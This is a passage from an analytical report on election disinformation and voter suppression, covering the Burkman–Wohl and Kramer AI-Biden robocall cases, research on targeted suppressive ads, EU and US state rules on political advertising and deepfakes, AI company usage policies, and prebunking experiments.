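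Burkman and Wohl's emails are unusually clear evidence of targeting. Wohl had proposed "a voter suppression effort" the year before. He hired the speaker through an advertisement for a "Black Female" voice, and told Burkman they should send the recording to "black neighborhoods" in cities such as Detroit and Philadelphia. Judge Victor Marrero found that their choice of neighbourhoods was "not accidental or random", according to Law & Crime.

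Call records show which numbers the message went to, but not how many people listened. The Michigan Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025) reports that it went to nearly 12,000 numbers in Detroit. The day after the calls, Burkman told Wohl that he loved getting "angry black call backs", which suggests that some listeners were not fooled.

Others were frightened. Eight voters sued, and two of them testified that they had planned to vote by mail because they feared catching COVID-19, but voted in person because of the call. One of the two, Gene Steinberg, had an old conviction for a nonviolent offence. When he later moved, he decided not to register again because he didn't want anyone to use his information to intimidate him. Another plaintiff, who had medical debts, found the call "highly persuasive". People who join a lawsuit are probably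 more upset than most who got the call, so we can't use these eight to estimate how many of the 85,000 changed their plans.

Marrero ordered Burkman and Wohl to call everyone again and explain that the message had been false, but the order came nine weeks after the original calls and only six days before the election. The Federal Judicial Center's *Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail* (2023) reports that the men's lawyer responded with a letter about the difficulties of complying.

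In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, nearly 10,000 people got a call with an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The fake Biden told people to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November. Kramer aimed the calls at likely Democratic voters, not at an ethnic or linguistic community, but he could have used the same method on any list of phone numbers.

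Kramer paid only $100 less for his recording than Wohl had paid his voice actress. AI mainly helped Kramer by letting him use a real person's authority, whereas Wohl had to invent a speaker, Tamika Taylor.

The legal results differed in a way that has little to do with AI:

| | Burkman and Wohl | Kramer |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal cases | Pleaded guilty in Ohio and no contest in Michigan | Acquitted on all 22 charges |
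| Sentence | Ohio: probation, fines and 500 hours of helping people register to vote; Michigan: one year's probation | None |
| Federal lawsuit | Lost without a trial in 2023, then agreed to pay $393,000 over time | Lost by default in 2025; owes three voters $7,500 each |
| Federal regulator's fine against Kramer | – | $6 million |

Ramer reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Kramer testified he had wanted to warn people about AI. Kramer also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national Democratic Party hadn't sanctioned the primary, making it a meaningless straw poll. He denied impersonating a candidate, saying that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden hadn't put himself on the ballot.

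The civil case required less proof, and because Kramer never appeared in court, the judges treated the voters' allegations as true without weighing his defence. The judgment permanently forbids him to send deceptive AI robocalls of this kind. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refuses to pay the voters or the fine.

The evidence on behaviour is limited here too. In *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire said that all three voters who sued had realised the caller wasn't Biden, and had voted. But people who sue over a fake call are more likely than others to have recognised it as fake.

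Both sets of calls did harm that would not show up in turnout figures. In Detroit, a programme of the National Coalition on Black Civic Participation switched its call-centre staff from encouraging people to fill in the census to giving out accurate information about voting. The League of Women Voters had to spend money and staff time reassuring people in New Hampshire.

### Spanish-speaking and immigrant voters

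A message can discourage eligible voters without containing a false statement. The *Q4 2024 Snapshot* (2024) from DDIA, a group that studies disinformation among Latinos, reports that in September 2024 an organisation allied with Trump launched Spanish-language advertisements in battleground states that warned noncitizens not to vote. Noncitizens can't legally vote in federal elections, so a fact-checker would probably rate such a warning as accurate.

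The advertisements could discourage naturalised citizens from voting. Someone who became a citizen last year might wonder whether the authorities have updated her records, and decide that voting isn't worth the risk. The sponsor could reply that many noncitizens speak Spanish and that it wanted only to prevent illegal votes. To find out which effect was larger, researchers would have to compare turnout among naturalised citizens who did and didn't see the advertisements.

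By 2026 immigrant voters had more to fear. Riccardi (2026) reports in *DHS official promises that federal immigration agents won't be at polling places* that a Department of Homeland Security official made this promise to state election administrators in February, ahead of the November midterms. The promise addressed one of Democrats' greatest fears about the election. Amid such fears, even someone who follows the news closely could believe a false text about agents outside a particular polling station. Citizens might also stay away to protect relatives who aren't citizens.

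Falsehoods about election fraud also reached Spanish speakers before the midterms. WLRN (2026), a public radio station in Miami, reported that media monitors had seen a surge in fabricated claims about elections, including the old claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. Martina Guzman, who created VERDAD, a tool for monitoring Spanish-language radio, said these narratives were "bubbling up". Such a tool can record what stations broadcast, which matters because few outsiders listen, but it can't show what listeners believed. A listener who thinks an earlier election was stolen might give up on voting or become more determined to vote.

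### Whether suppressive advertisements reduce turnout

Researchers can't ethically send thousands of people lies about voting and count how many stay at home. The best evidence on behaviour therefore comes from observing people who saw such messages, which makes it harder to tell what the messages caused.

Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, recruited a sample that resembled the American adult population. For the last six weeks of the 2016 campaign, participants used software that recorded the advertisements Facebook showed them. The analysis of which participants saw which advertisements covers 10,441 people who also completed a survey. After the election, two companies matched participants to official records of who had voted.

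The researchers identified 59,771 suppressive advertisements of four kinds: calls to boycott the election, deceptive information, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate directed at that candidate's own supporters. All came from groups, including the IRA, that had not reported their activities to the federal authorities.

Non-white people living in majority-non-white counties in battleground states saw more of these advertisements than others did. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for income, education and party, although it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). This is good evidence of who the advertisements reached, because the software recorded what appeared on each person's screen.

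To estimate the effect on turnout, Kim and colleagues gave more weight to some of the people who hadn't seen a suppressive advertisement, so that the two groups matched on 35 characteristics, including party, income and past voting. They then made several comparisons:

| People who saw a suppressive advertisement, compared with | Difference in turnout |
|---|---|
| Everyone who saw none | −1.9 pp |
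| People who saw only other political advertisements | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| People who saw no political advertisements | No significant difference |
| Non-white people in mostly non-white battleground counties only: those who saw none | −17.3 pp |

The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −3.2 to −0.5 points for the first result. The researchers also checked whether seeing the advertisements in 2016 was associated with turnout in 2012, which the advertisements couldn't have affected, and found little sign of a spurious effect.

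Still, the people who saw these advertisements may have differed in ways that the 35 characteristics missed. Kim and colleagues argue that self-selection isn't a problem because users don't choose their advertisements, but Facebook's delivery algorithm chooses for them, partly by predicting what each person will respond to. If it showed boycott messages to people who were already losing interest in the election, those people would have voted at a lower rate anyway. Another reason for caution is that the effect is statistically clear only when the researchers combine two comparison groups, as the second and third rows of the table show.

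The definition of suppression is also a problem because it covers both advertisements for Jill Stein and messages such as "Don't go to vote". An advertisement for Stein may take a vote from Clinton, but it doesn't ask anyone to stay at home. Grouping the two makes it hard to know which kind of message lowered turnout.

The 17-point figure is hard to believe as an estimate of the advertisements' effect. It is about twice the effect of the Michigan letters about neighbours' voting records. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of their estimates for small groups are imprecise. They also report that turnout in the targeted group was 14.2 points lower than among white people elsewhere who saw no suppressive advertisements. That comparison mixes any effect of the advertisements with every other difference between the two groups, but their media brief presents it as evidence that the effect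 was "far more severe" among those targeted.

The brief also equates the average effect with 4.7 million lost votes. That is roughly 1.9 per cent of the 250 million American adults, so the figure seems to be based on every adult having seen a suppressive advertisement. If a quarter of them did, the loss would be about 1.2 million votes, assuming the advertisements caused the whole difference. The brief also gives Clinton's lead in the popular vote as 4.9 million, when it was about 2.9 million.

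Acronym's 2020 experiment is a useful comparison because it assigned people at random. Its advertisements lowered turnout among Trump leaners by an estimated 0.3 points, if at all. The advertisements didn't tell anyone to boycott the election, so the 2016 messages could have had a larger effect, but the estimate of 1.9 points is six times as large. The study by Kim and colleagues is a reason to take suppressive advertising seriously, but it is much better evidence that the advertising reached particular communities than of how many people in them it kept from voting.

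### Who believes and shares political falsehoods

The evidence on whether older voters are more easily misled depends on whether researchers measure what people share or what they believe. People often assume that older and less educated voters are the easiest to fool.

In *Less than you think* (2019), Andrew Guess, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker linked Americans' survey answers to their Facebook posts from the 2016 campaign. On average, users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites as the youngest adults. But about nine in ten of the older users shared none, so a small minority who shared many articles raised the average.

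*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 experiments with 11,561 Americans and found that older participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones, as were those who scored higher on tests of analytical thinking. Education made no significant difference. Participants were more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics.

Both findings can be right. Someone may share an article because it is funny or supports their side, without considering whether it is true. Older people who take online surveys may also be more comfortable with technology than others their age. Neither study supports singling out a whole age group for special protection or contempt.

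Both studies also concern news, whereas recognising a false claim about voting can depend on knowing the voting rules. A retired professor who is excellent at spotting partisan nonsense may not know whether her state accepts a misdated ballot envelope. Someone who first votes at 40, after becoming a citizen, may never have had a reason to learn the rules.

Language affects a person's ability to check a claim more than her ability to reason about it. De la Fuente and colleagues found that chatbots gave worse answers about voting rules in Spanish than in English. Two equally careful voters checking the same rumour in different languages could therefore reach different conclusions.

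### Honest outreach to the same communities

Deceptive senders have often posed as someone their audience would trust. The IRA called its page "Blacktivist", Wohl invented a civil rights organisation, and Kramer copied a Democratic president's voice.

The turnout experiments give some support to this idea. The messages Outvote's users sent to their own friends seem to have raised turnout far more than Vote.org's mass texts. The estimate for Outvote is very imprecise and the audiences weren't identical, but a friend's message probably works better than a stranger's. The Norwegian results for immigrants suggest that plain reminders can help too.

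An honest organisation can use the same lists and channels as a dishonest one. The Detroit call centre phoned the community that Burkman and Wohl had called, and a church or clinic could use a language model to text its members in Vietnamese at little cost. But if the woman in Philadelphia gets one text with the correct address of her polling place and another saying that the polling place has moved, both in good Vietnamese, she can't tell from the language which to trust. A nurse she knows at the clinic could help her choose, if the nurse has the right address.

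## Laws, platform rules and other safeguards

A nurse who knows the right address can correct a false text for one patient at a time. Lawmakers and technology companies can protect far more voters by preventing deceptive messages or making them easier to recognise. But many of their rules also hinder a campaign that only wants to send people the correct address in Vietnamese.

### Limiting data and audiences

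The European Union has gone furthest in restricting how campaigns choose their audiences. Its *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which the European Commission says has applied in full since 10 October 2025, allows the use of personal data to target online political advertising only if three conditions are met. Whoever controls the data must have collected it from the person herself. She must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent. The targeting must not involve profiling with sensitive data, which in EU law includes health, religion, ethnic origin and political opinions.

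In Europe, a campaign like the Philadelphia one could not legally target online advertisements using data bought from a broker or a prediction that someone depends on a clinic. An ordinary support score also seems to be prohibited, because it predicts a person's political opinions. The same restrictions apply to the algorithm a platform uses to deliver advertisements.

Parties can still write to their members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, as long as they don't use personal data to choose among them. A party could send a newsletter about clinics to its whole mailing list, but it couldn't pick out the subscribers who seem most worried about their health.

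These limits affect honest and dishonest campaigns equally. If one voter in ten agrees to political targeting, a campaign can reach only that tenth with personalised advertisements, whether it wants to explain a policy or mislead people about one. The voters who agree are probably more interested in politics than the rest. A campaign can still advertise in Vietnamese on a Vietnamese-language website, because choosing a website requires no data about its readers.

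The regulation doesn't restrict what an advertisement says, so a misleading claim about a clinic is as lawful as before. But the claim should be easier to discover. A targeted advertisement must come with information about which groups it was aimed at, what kinds of data the sender used, how many people received it and whether AI helped to choose them. Journalists, researchers and rival politicians can also request this information, so a candidate could find out who had received an attack on him. But the companies have up to a month to answer, and the election may be over by then.

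Such notices probably help journalists and opponents more than the people who see the advertisements, because the warnings that Carrella and colleagues tested did not remove the advantage of microtargeting.

### Who lost when Meta and Google withdrew

Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political advertising in the EU rather than comply with EU rules on it. Google blamed "significant new operational challenges and legal uncertainties" in a November 2024 statement quoted in Cnam's *Présentation de l’équipe sur les publicités politiques en ligne* (2025). Meta followed in July 2025, and Pulse-Z reports that the company complained of "unworkable requirements".

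AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025) calls the result a disaster for transparency. Google deleted seven years of European political advertisements from its archive, and the EU's own archive was not due to open before April 2026. In the meantime, outsiders had to rely on sponsors' own reports. Only 43 of 65 campaigns in the 2025 Dutch election reported which media they had used.

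Centrist parties had accounted for at least half of party spending on Meta's platforms in eight of the ten EU countries that AlgoSoc examined. The loss of targeting also affected smaller parties and local candidates. Parties that represent pensioners or animal rights activists had used it to find their few supporters cheaply, and local candidates had used it to avoid paying to reach people who couldn't vote for them.

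The precise targeting that regulators feared was less common than simpler targeting. Across 113 elections worldwide, advertisements with three or more targeting criteria made up a median of about 7 per cent of spending on Meta advertisements. Most advertisers used a single criterion, usually location.

*The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation*, by Who Targets Me, which monitors political advertising, argues that the withdrawal helped the far right in Germany. Parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75 per cent of that, or about €385,000. The Greens spent around ten times as much as the AfD, and the two largest mainstream parties each spent around five times as much. Who Targets Me concludes that the loss of these advertisements probably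 helped to shape a later state election in Saxony-Anhalt.

The spending figures show which parties lost advertising, but not how many votes it had been winning them. Experiments have found that campaign advertising has very small effects on votes, so the centrist parties probably lost few votes without it. The AfD may have gained more from influencers and from algorithms that favour emotional posts, but it already had those advantages before the withdrawal.

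In Hungary, Google and Meta's withdrawal from political advertising should have hurt the government most. EDMO's *The Houdini Ads* reports that government-affiliated advertisers paid for 87 per cent of the roughly €10.6 million spent on political advertisements on the two platforms in the first nine months of 2025. But many advertisements still got through. Arning, who studied the April 2026 election for the civil liberties group Liberties, found that paid political content had become harder to trace instead of disappearing. On TikTok, which had long banned political advertising, Liberties thought the main risk was covert payments to influencers, though outsiders can see little of what happens there.

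Researchers in Cyprus also found election advertisements on sale despite the bans, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*. A platform's ban stops honest parties from advertising there, but a sender willing to disguise its advertisements can continue, and no longer appears in a political archive.

### Labels and bans in American states

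American lawmakers have mostly regulated the content of messages. Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) cites a June 2026 count of 31 states with laws on election deepfakes. In 28 of them, a sponsor can show a deepfake if it carries a label. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain deepfakes even with a label. Two laws passed in 2026 show the difference:

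| | Louisiana | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Certain advertisements that falsely depict a candidate need an AI warning | Bans certain realistic false depictions of a person, with or without a warning |
| What makes it a crime | The warning is missing, and the advertisement damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters | The sender acts knowingly or recklessly, with an aim such as influencing a vote, and harms or means to harm a voter |
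| Maximum penalty | $2,000 and two years in prison | $5,000 and five years in prison |

Louisiana's law on advertisements leaves out candidates for federal office, so a fabricated video of a candidate for Congress needs no warning there. Maryland's law doesn't define "harm", and misleading voters about a candidate doesn't automatically count as harm. Neither law would apply to the text about the clinic, because it contains no fabricated image or voice.

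Many of the laws apply only in the run-up to an election. This period is usually 90 days, but in Texas it is 30, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Who can enforce the laws also varies. In most states the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue to have it taken down, but in Maryland only the state can act, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

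Oregon's 2024 disclosure law got its first test in 2026, when Jonathan Lockwood, a candidate in a Republican primary for Congress, posted AI videos without a label. In one, the Democratic congresswoman Janelle Bynum hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In another, she and the state's governor threaten terrified children in a Satanic ritual. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) reports that the second video had over 300,000 views on Facebook by July. A Democratic candidate from another district complained, and the Secretary of State's office began an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to $10,000.

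The law covers "a depiction that a reasonable person would believe is of a real individual", if the events shown did not happen. A reasonable person would recognise Bynum in the video but would not believe she has claws. If recognising her is enough, Lockwood needed a label. If viewers must also believe the scene, he probably didn't, and he could also appeal to the law's satire exemption. MultiState lists Oregon as a state that bans deepfakes outright, but this investigation is about a missing label.

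Lockwood lost the primary in May, and the state was still investigating in July, so the law did not help people who saw his videos before they voted. The office's only other active investigation under the law concerned a county candidate who may have used AI-generated images of herself. That is a much less worrying use of AI than the ones that led to these laws, but candidates who use AI only to improve their own photographs may need legal advice.

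There is still no federal rule on AI in campaign advertisements, as the lawyer Shapanka pointed out shortly before the elections in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*. *The Federal and State Legislative Landscape on the Use of AI* (Kuckuk, 2025) describes a bill from the previous Congress that would have banned deceptive AI-made political advertisements. Two Democrats reintroduced a ban in July 2026, according to *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (IANS, 2026).

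State lawmakers were also considering new rules before the midterms. The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) reported in August that California lawmakers were trying again to regulate AI-generated campaign content. In Utah, Balderree's *Prohibiting AI Election Interference* (2026) proposed banning realistic deepfakes for 45 days before an election. Nothing seems to have changed in the month after the midterms, but most state legislatures don't meet until January.

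### The free-speech objection

California's earlier laws failed in court. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a YouTuber, posted a video, labelled as a parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and in September signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say they sued within minutes (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024).

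Judges have since ruled against laws in three states:

| Law | What it required | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | No deceptive deepfakes of candidates in election messages; satire needed a label | Mostly blocked in October 2024; unconstitutional in August 2025 |
| California, AB 2655 | Large platforms had to act on deceptive election content | Invalid in August 2025 because it conflicted with federal law |
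| Hawaii, Act 191 | No reckless distribution of deceptive media that might harm a candidate or change votes, unless it carried a disclaimer | Unconstitutional in January 2026 |
| Montana | Labels on negative advertisements that used AI deceptively | Probably unconstitutional; blocked in September 2026 for one group and its coordinator |

The objection is that political speech needs the most protection because it often criticises the people who write and enforce the rules. Newsom had publicly attacked Kohls's video before he signed the bills. He has also often posted deepfakes mocking Trump, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). A governor of either party could be tempted to treat his own videos as satire and his opponents' as deception.

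Vague definitions make this risk worse. California could not say whether Kohls's video broke its law, so a more cautious satirist might not have posted it. Hawaii's law applied to media that merely risked harming a candidate's "electoral prospects" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Most political criticism is meant to harm those prospects. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the judge as finding that the law also discriminated between speakers. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed her decision to strike down the law as a victory for satire.

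A required label can also be a heavy burden. According to *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law* (Goldman, 2024), California's label would have covered the whole frame of Kohls's video. The court later added that a disclaimer would "kill the joke". It thought the state should have relied on fact-checking and letting people answer the video, instead of censoring it.

California argued in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024) that its election deepfake law restricted only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. Defamation law already punishes some false statements about real people, so a ban on fabricated confessions would not create a new kind of exception to free speech protection. But JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election* (2024) reports that the judge found the law much broader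 than defamation law, because it covered content "reasonably likely" to hurt a reputation even if nobody was harmed. A spokesman for Governor Newsom told Fortune (2024) that satire remained "alive and well in California".

Supporters of regulation have a better reply to the idea that people can answer a false message, which is that a candidate can't answer one he never sees, such as a text to 500 people. He can sue for defamation if he finds out, but he is unlikely to win before the election. New Hampshire voters won their case against Steve Kramer more than a year after his fake Biden calls. However, this is a weak defence of the laws in the table, because they mostly dealt with videos that anyone could watch and criticise.

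In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) propose punishing particular kinds of election deception, whatever tool the sender uses. They argue that a liar can avoid a law with a narrow definition of AI by switching tools, while a broad definition may cover ordinary photo editing and even autocomplete. Their approach works well for lies about when, where and how to vote, which are easy to check and have little value as political debate. Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl's convictions for robocalls to Black neighbourhoods didn't depend on any law about AI.

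Legal punishment works less well for a false attack on a politician. "He will close your clinic" is a prediction about what someone will do in office, and a court that could punish it could also punish a sincere warning that turned out to be wrong. A law narrow enough to protect honest critics will therefore probably leave many misleading attacks legal.

The courts haven't settled how narrow a law has to be. In 2024 the California judge suggested that a simple label requirement might be constitutional. Montana's law was mainly a label requirement and applied only to negative advertisements, but a judge still found it likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026) also describes it as a disclosure law. The order protects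 only Dan Bartel, a former legislator, and the committee whose advertising he coordinates, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports. The Babylon Bee, the satirical website that won the Hawaii case, has also challenged New Mexico's label law in its *Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026).

States have even less power over platforms. The California court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) held that the state law conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. California has appealed. Platforms can still set their own rules. Reuters reports that Meta and X label some AI-made content, but both have replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users.

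### AI voices and automated texts

Rules on phone calls apply to AI-generated voices whether or not the message is true. In February 2024, less than three weeks after Kramer's calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on telephone calls. Callers generally need a person's consent before using such a voice to call their mobile phone. The ruling makes mass deception by phone legally riskier, but a candidate who uses an AI copy of her own voice to give voters accurate information in Vietnamese needs the same consent.

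The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number that the calls came from, which would have been illegal with a human voice too. Its ruling on AI covers only voices, so it doesn't prohibit text messages written by a language model. A California law in force since 2019 bans bots that hide what they are in order to deceive people about a vote, but it applies to online communication, which may not include text messages. In most states, there seem to be no rules specifically for campaign chatbots that reply in writing.

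### Whether labels work

Labels are the most popular legal safeguard, but most of the AI-made advertisements counted in 2026 had none. Even when sponsors add them, the benefits seem modest. The Kansas Press Association article describes two experiments on misleading AI-generated images, with 7,579 Americans in total. People who saw warning labels were less likely to believe the posts' claims, but labels that only identified an image as AI-generated did little to change people's willingness to share or otherwise engage with it.

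Daniel Schiff, who studies deepfakes at Purdue University, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers don't prevent false advertisements from persuading voters. A label can still reduce belief without removing the effect of what people have seen, as in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with deepfake videos.

Labels can also make people doubt true information. The Kansas Press Association describes another experiment in which people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were accurate. A voter might therefore trust a correct Vietnamese translation of her polling-place details less because the sender disclosed that AI had translated it, even though the disclosure doesn't show whether the address is right.

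Disclosure may also reduce support for the sender. Kuckuk (2025), of the National Conference of State Legislatures, told Vermont lawmakers that labels have small effects, that their wording matters and that they may hurt the campaign that uses them. If so, campaigns that obey a disclosure rule are at a disadvantage to those that ignore it. People also dislike AI outreach in general, which gives chatbot operators a similar reason not to disclose that they use AI.

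Labelling some fakes could make the others more convincing. Suppose 20 of 100 political videos are deepfakes and sponsors label only five of them. A viewer who assumes that every unlabelled video is real will be wrong about 15 of the remaining 95, or about one in six. Without any labels, she would not have this reason to trust those 15 videos.

### What AI companies allow

The companies that run language models can refuse to produce a message, and their written policies differ considerably. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and attempts to discourage voting. Anthropic had also banned most campaign content, but in September 2025 it narrowed its rules to focus on deception and voter targeting. Google's December 2024 policy prohibited deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes, but it did not ban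 campaigning in general.

These policies would treat the Philadelphia campaign differently. OpenAI's ban would cover both the polling-place text and the attack, since a campaign sent both to win votes. Anthropic's might also cover both, because the campaign used a database to choose and tailor them. Google's would be more likely to allow the honest text, but it would stop the attack only if someone decided that the claim about the clinic was misleading. A broad ban is easier to apply because nobody has to judge whether a message is true, but it also blocks useful messages.

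Enforcing a policy is harder than writing one. In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, models from all three companies argued about immigration and the minimum wage when told to. Such arguments aren't necessarily campaigning, but a model that will produce them can easily produce campaign messages too, and a company can rarely tell from a single request who will receive the answer. It is more likely to notice an account that produces a million political texts, unless they come through a vendor with many other customers.

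A developer can forbid deceptive uses in the licence of a downloadable model, but it can't monitor campaigns that run the model on their own computers or cut off their access. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that even a small free model can be persuasive, so a campaign that OpenAI turns away can use one instead. OpenAI's refusal therefore mostly affects campaigns that lack the technical skills to do this or want to follow the rules.

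Some companies also add hidden marks to a model's output. The Techdirt post collection *deepfakes*, by Masnick, Beadon and colleagues, discusses the watermark that Anthropic introduced in 2026 in response to the EU's AI Act. A text watermark makes the model slightly more likely to choose certain words, a pattern that software can detect in a long enough passage. Masnick argues that the watermark will mainly burden people who use the technology properly. It is also of little use against campaign texts, because 30 words are usually too few to reveal the pattern, and someone who runs a downloadable model can leave the watermark out.

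### Warning voters in advance

Election officials can also prepare voters for a false claim before they hear it. Psychologists call this prebunking and liken it to a vaccine, because people see a weakened version of the falsehood together with the reasons it is wrong. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested warnings written by GPT-4o on 5,432 registered American voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 presidential election.

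The warnings covered rumours about noncitizens voting or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. About nine in ten participants discussed the material with a chatbot, and the rest read an article. A control group got AI-written material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumours, and rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10. The researchers surveyed 4,385 participants again about a week after the election.

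| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Effect straight away | Effect after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours that the warning covered | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in the rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Average belief before the experiment was about 4.7, so the warnings changed it only slightly. But reading the rumours raised belief by about 0.19 points in the control group, while belief fell by about 0.13 among those who had been warned. The warning more than cancelled the immediate effect of reading the rumours, and about three-fifths of the warning's effect remained after the election.

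Surprisingly, the warnings had a larger effect on rumours they didn't mention. Perhaps they made people more sceptical of election rumours in general, but the articles participants then read restored some belief in the rumours they had been warned about.

The gain in confidence in the election was less durable. After Trump won, Republicans became much more confident in the count and Democrats became less confident, and these shifts were several times larger than the effect of the warnings. The warnings did not significantly change people's confidence that their own ballot would be counted correctly.

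Articles and chatbots worked about equally well, although only 624 people were in the article groups, too few to rule out a modest difference. This helps election offices, because an article is cheaper, can't generate a false answer and is easy to check before publication. It also places no burden on honest campaigns. But the participants were members of a survey panel, and many voters will never open such an article. The Texas information campaign of 2024 showed that success in a survey may not carry over to a real election.

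Officials also have to guess which falsehoods are coming. They can easily prepare for rumours about dead voters, which return at almost every election, but they can't write a rebuttal in advance to an invented scandal that a sender will text to 500 people. Since June 2026, Maryland has combined its deepfake ban with a requirement that its chief election official correct misinformation about voting when it is credibly reported. The official can also ask a court to order its removal, but somebody still has to report the message. For the woman in Philadelphia, a warning in Vietnamese at the start of October could be more useful, if it gave her a number to call whenever a text said that her polling place had moved.
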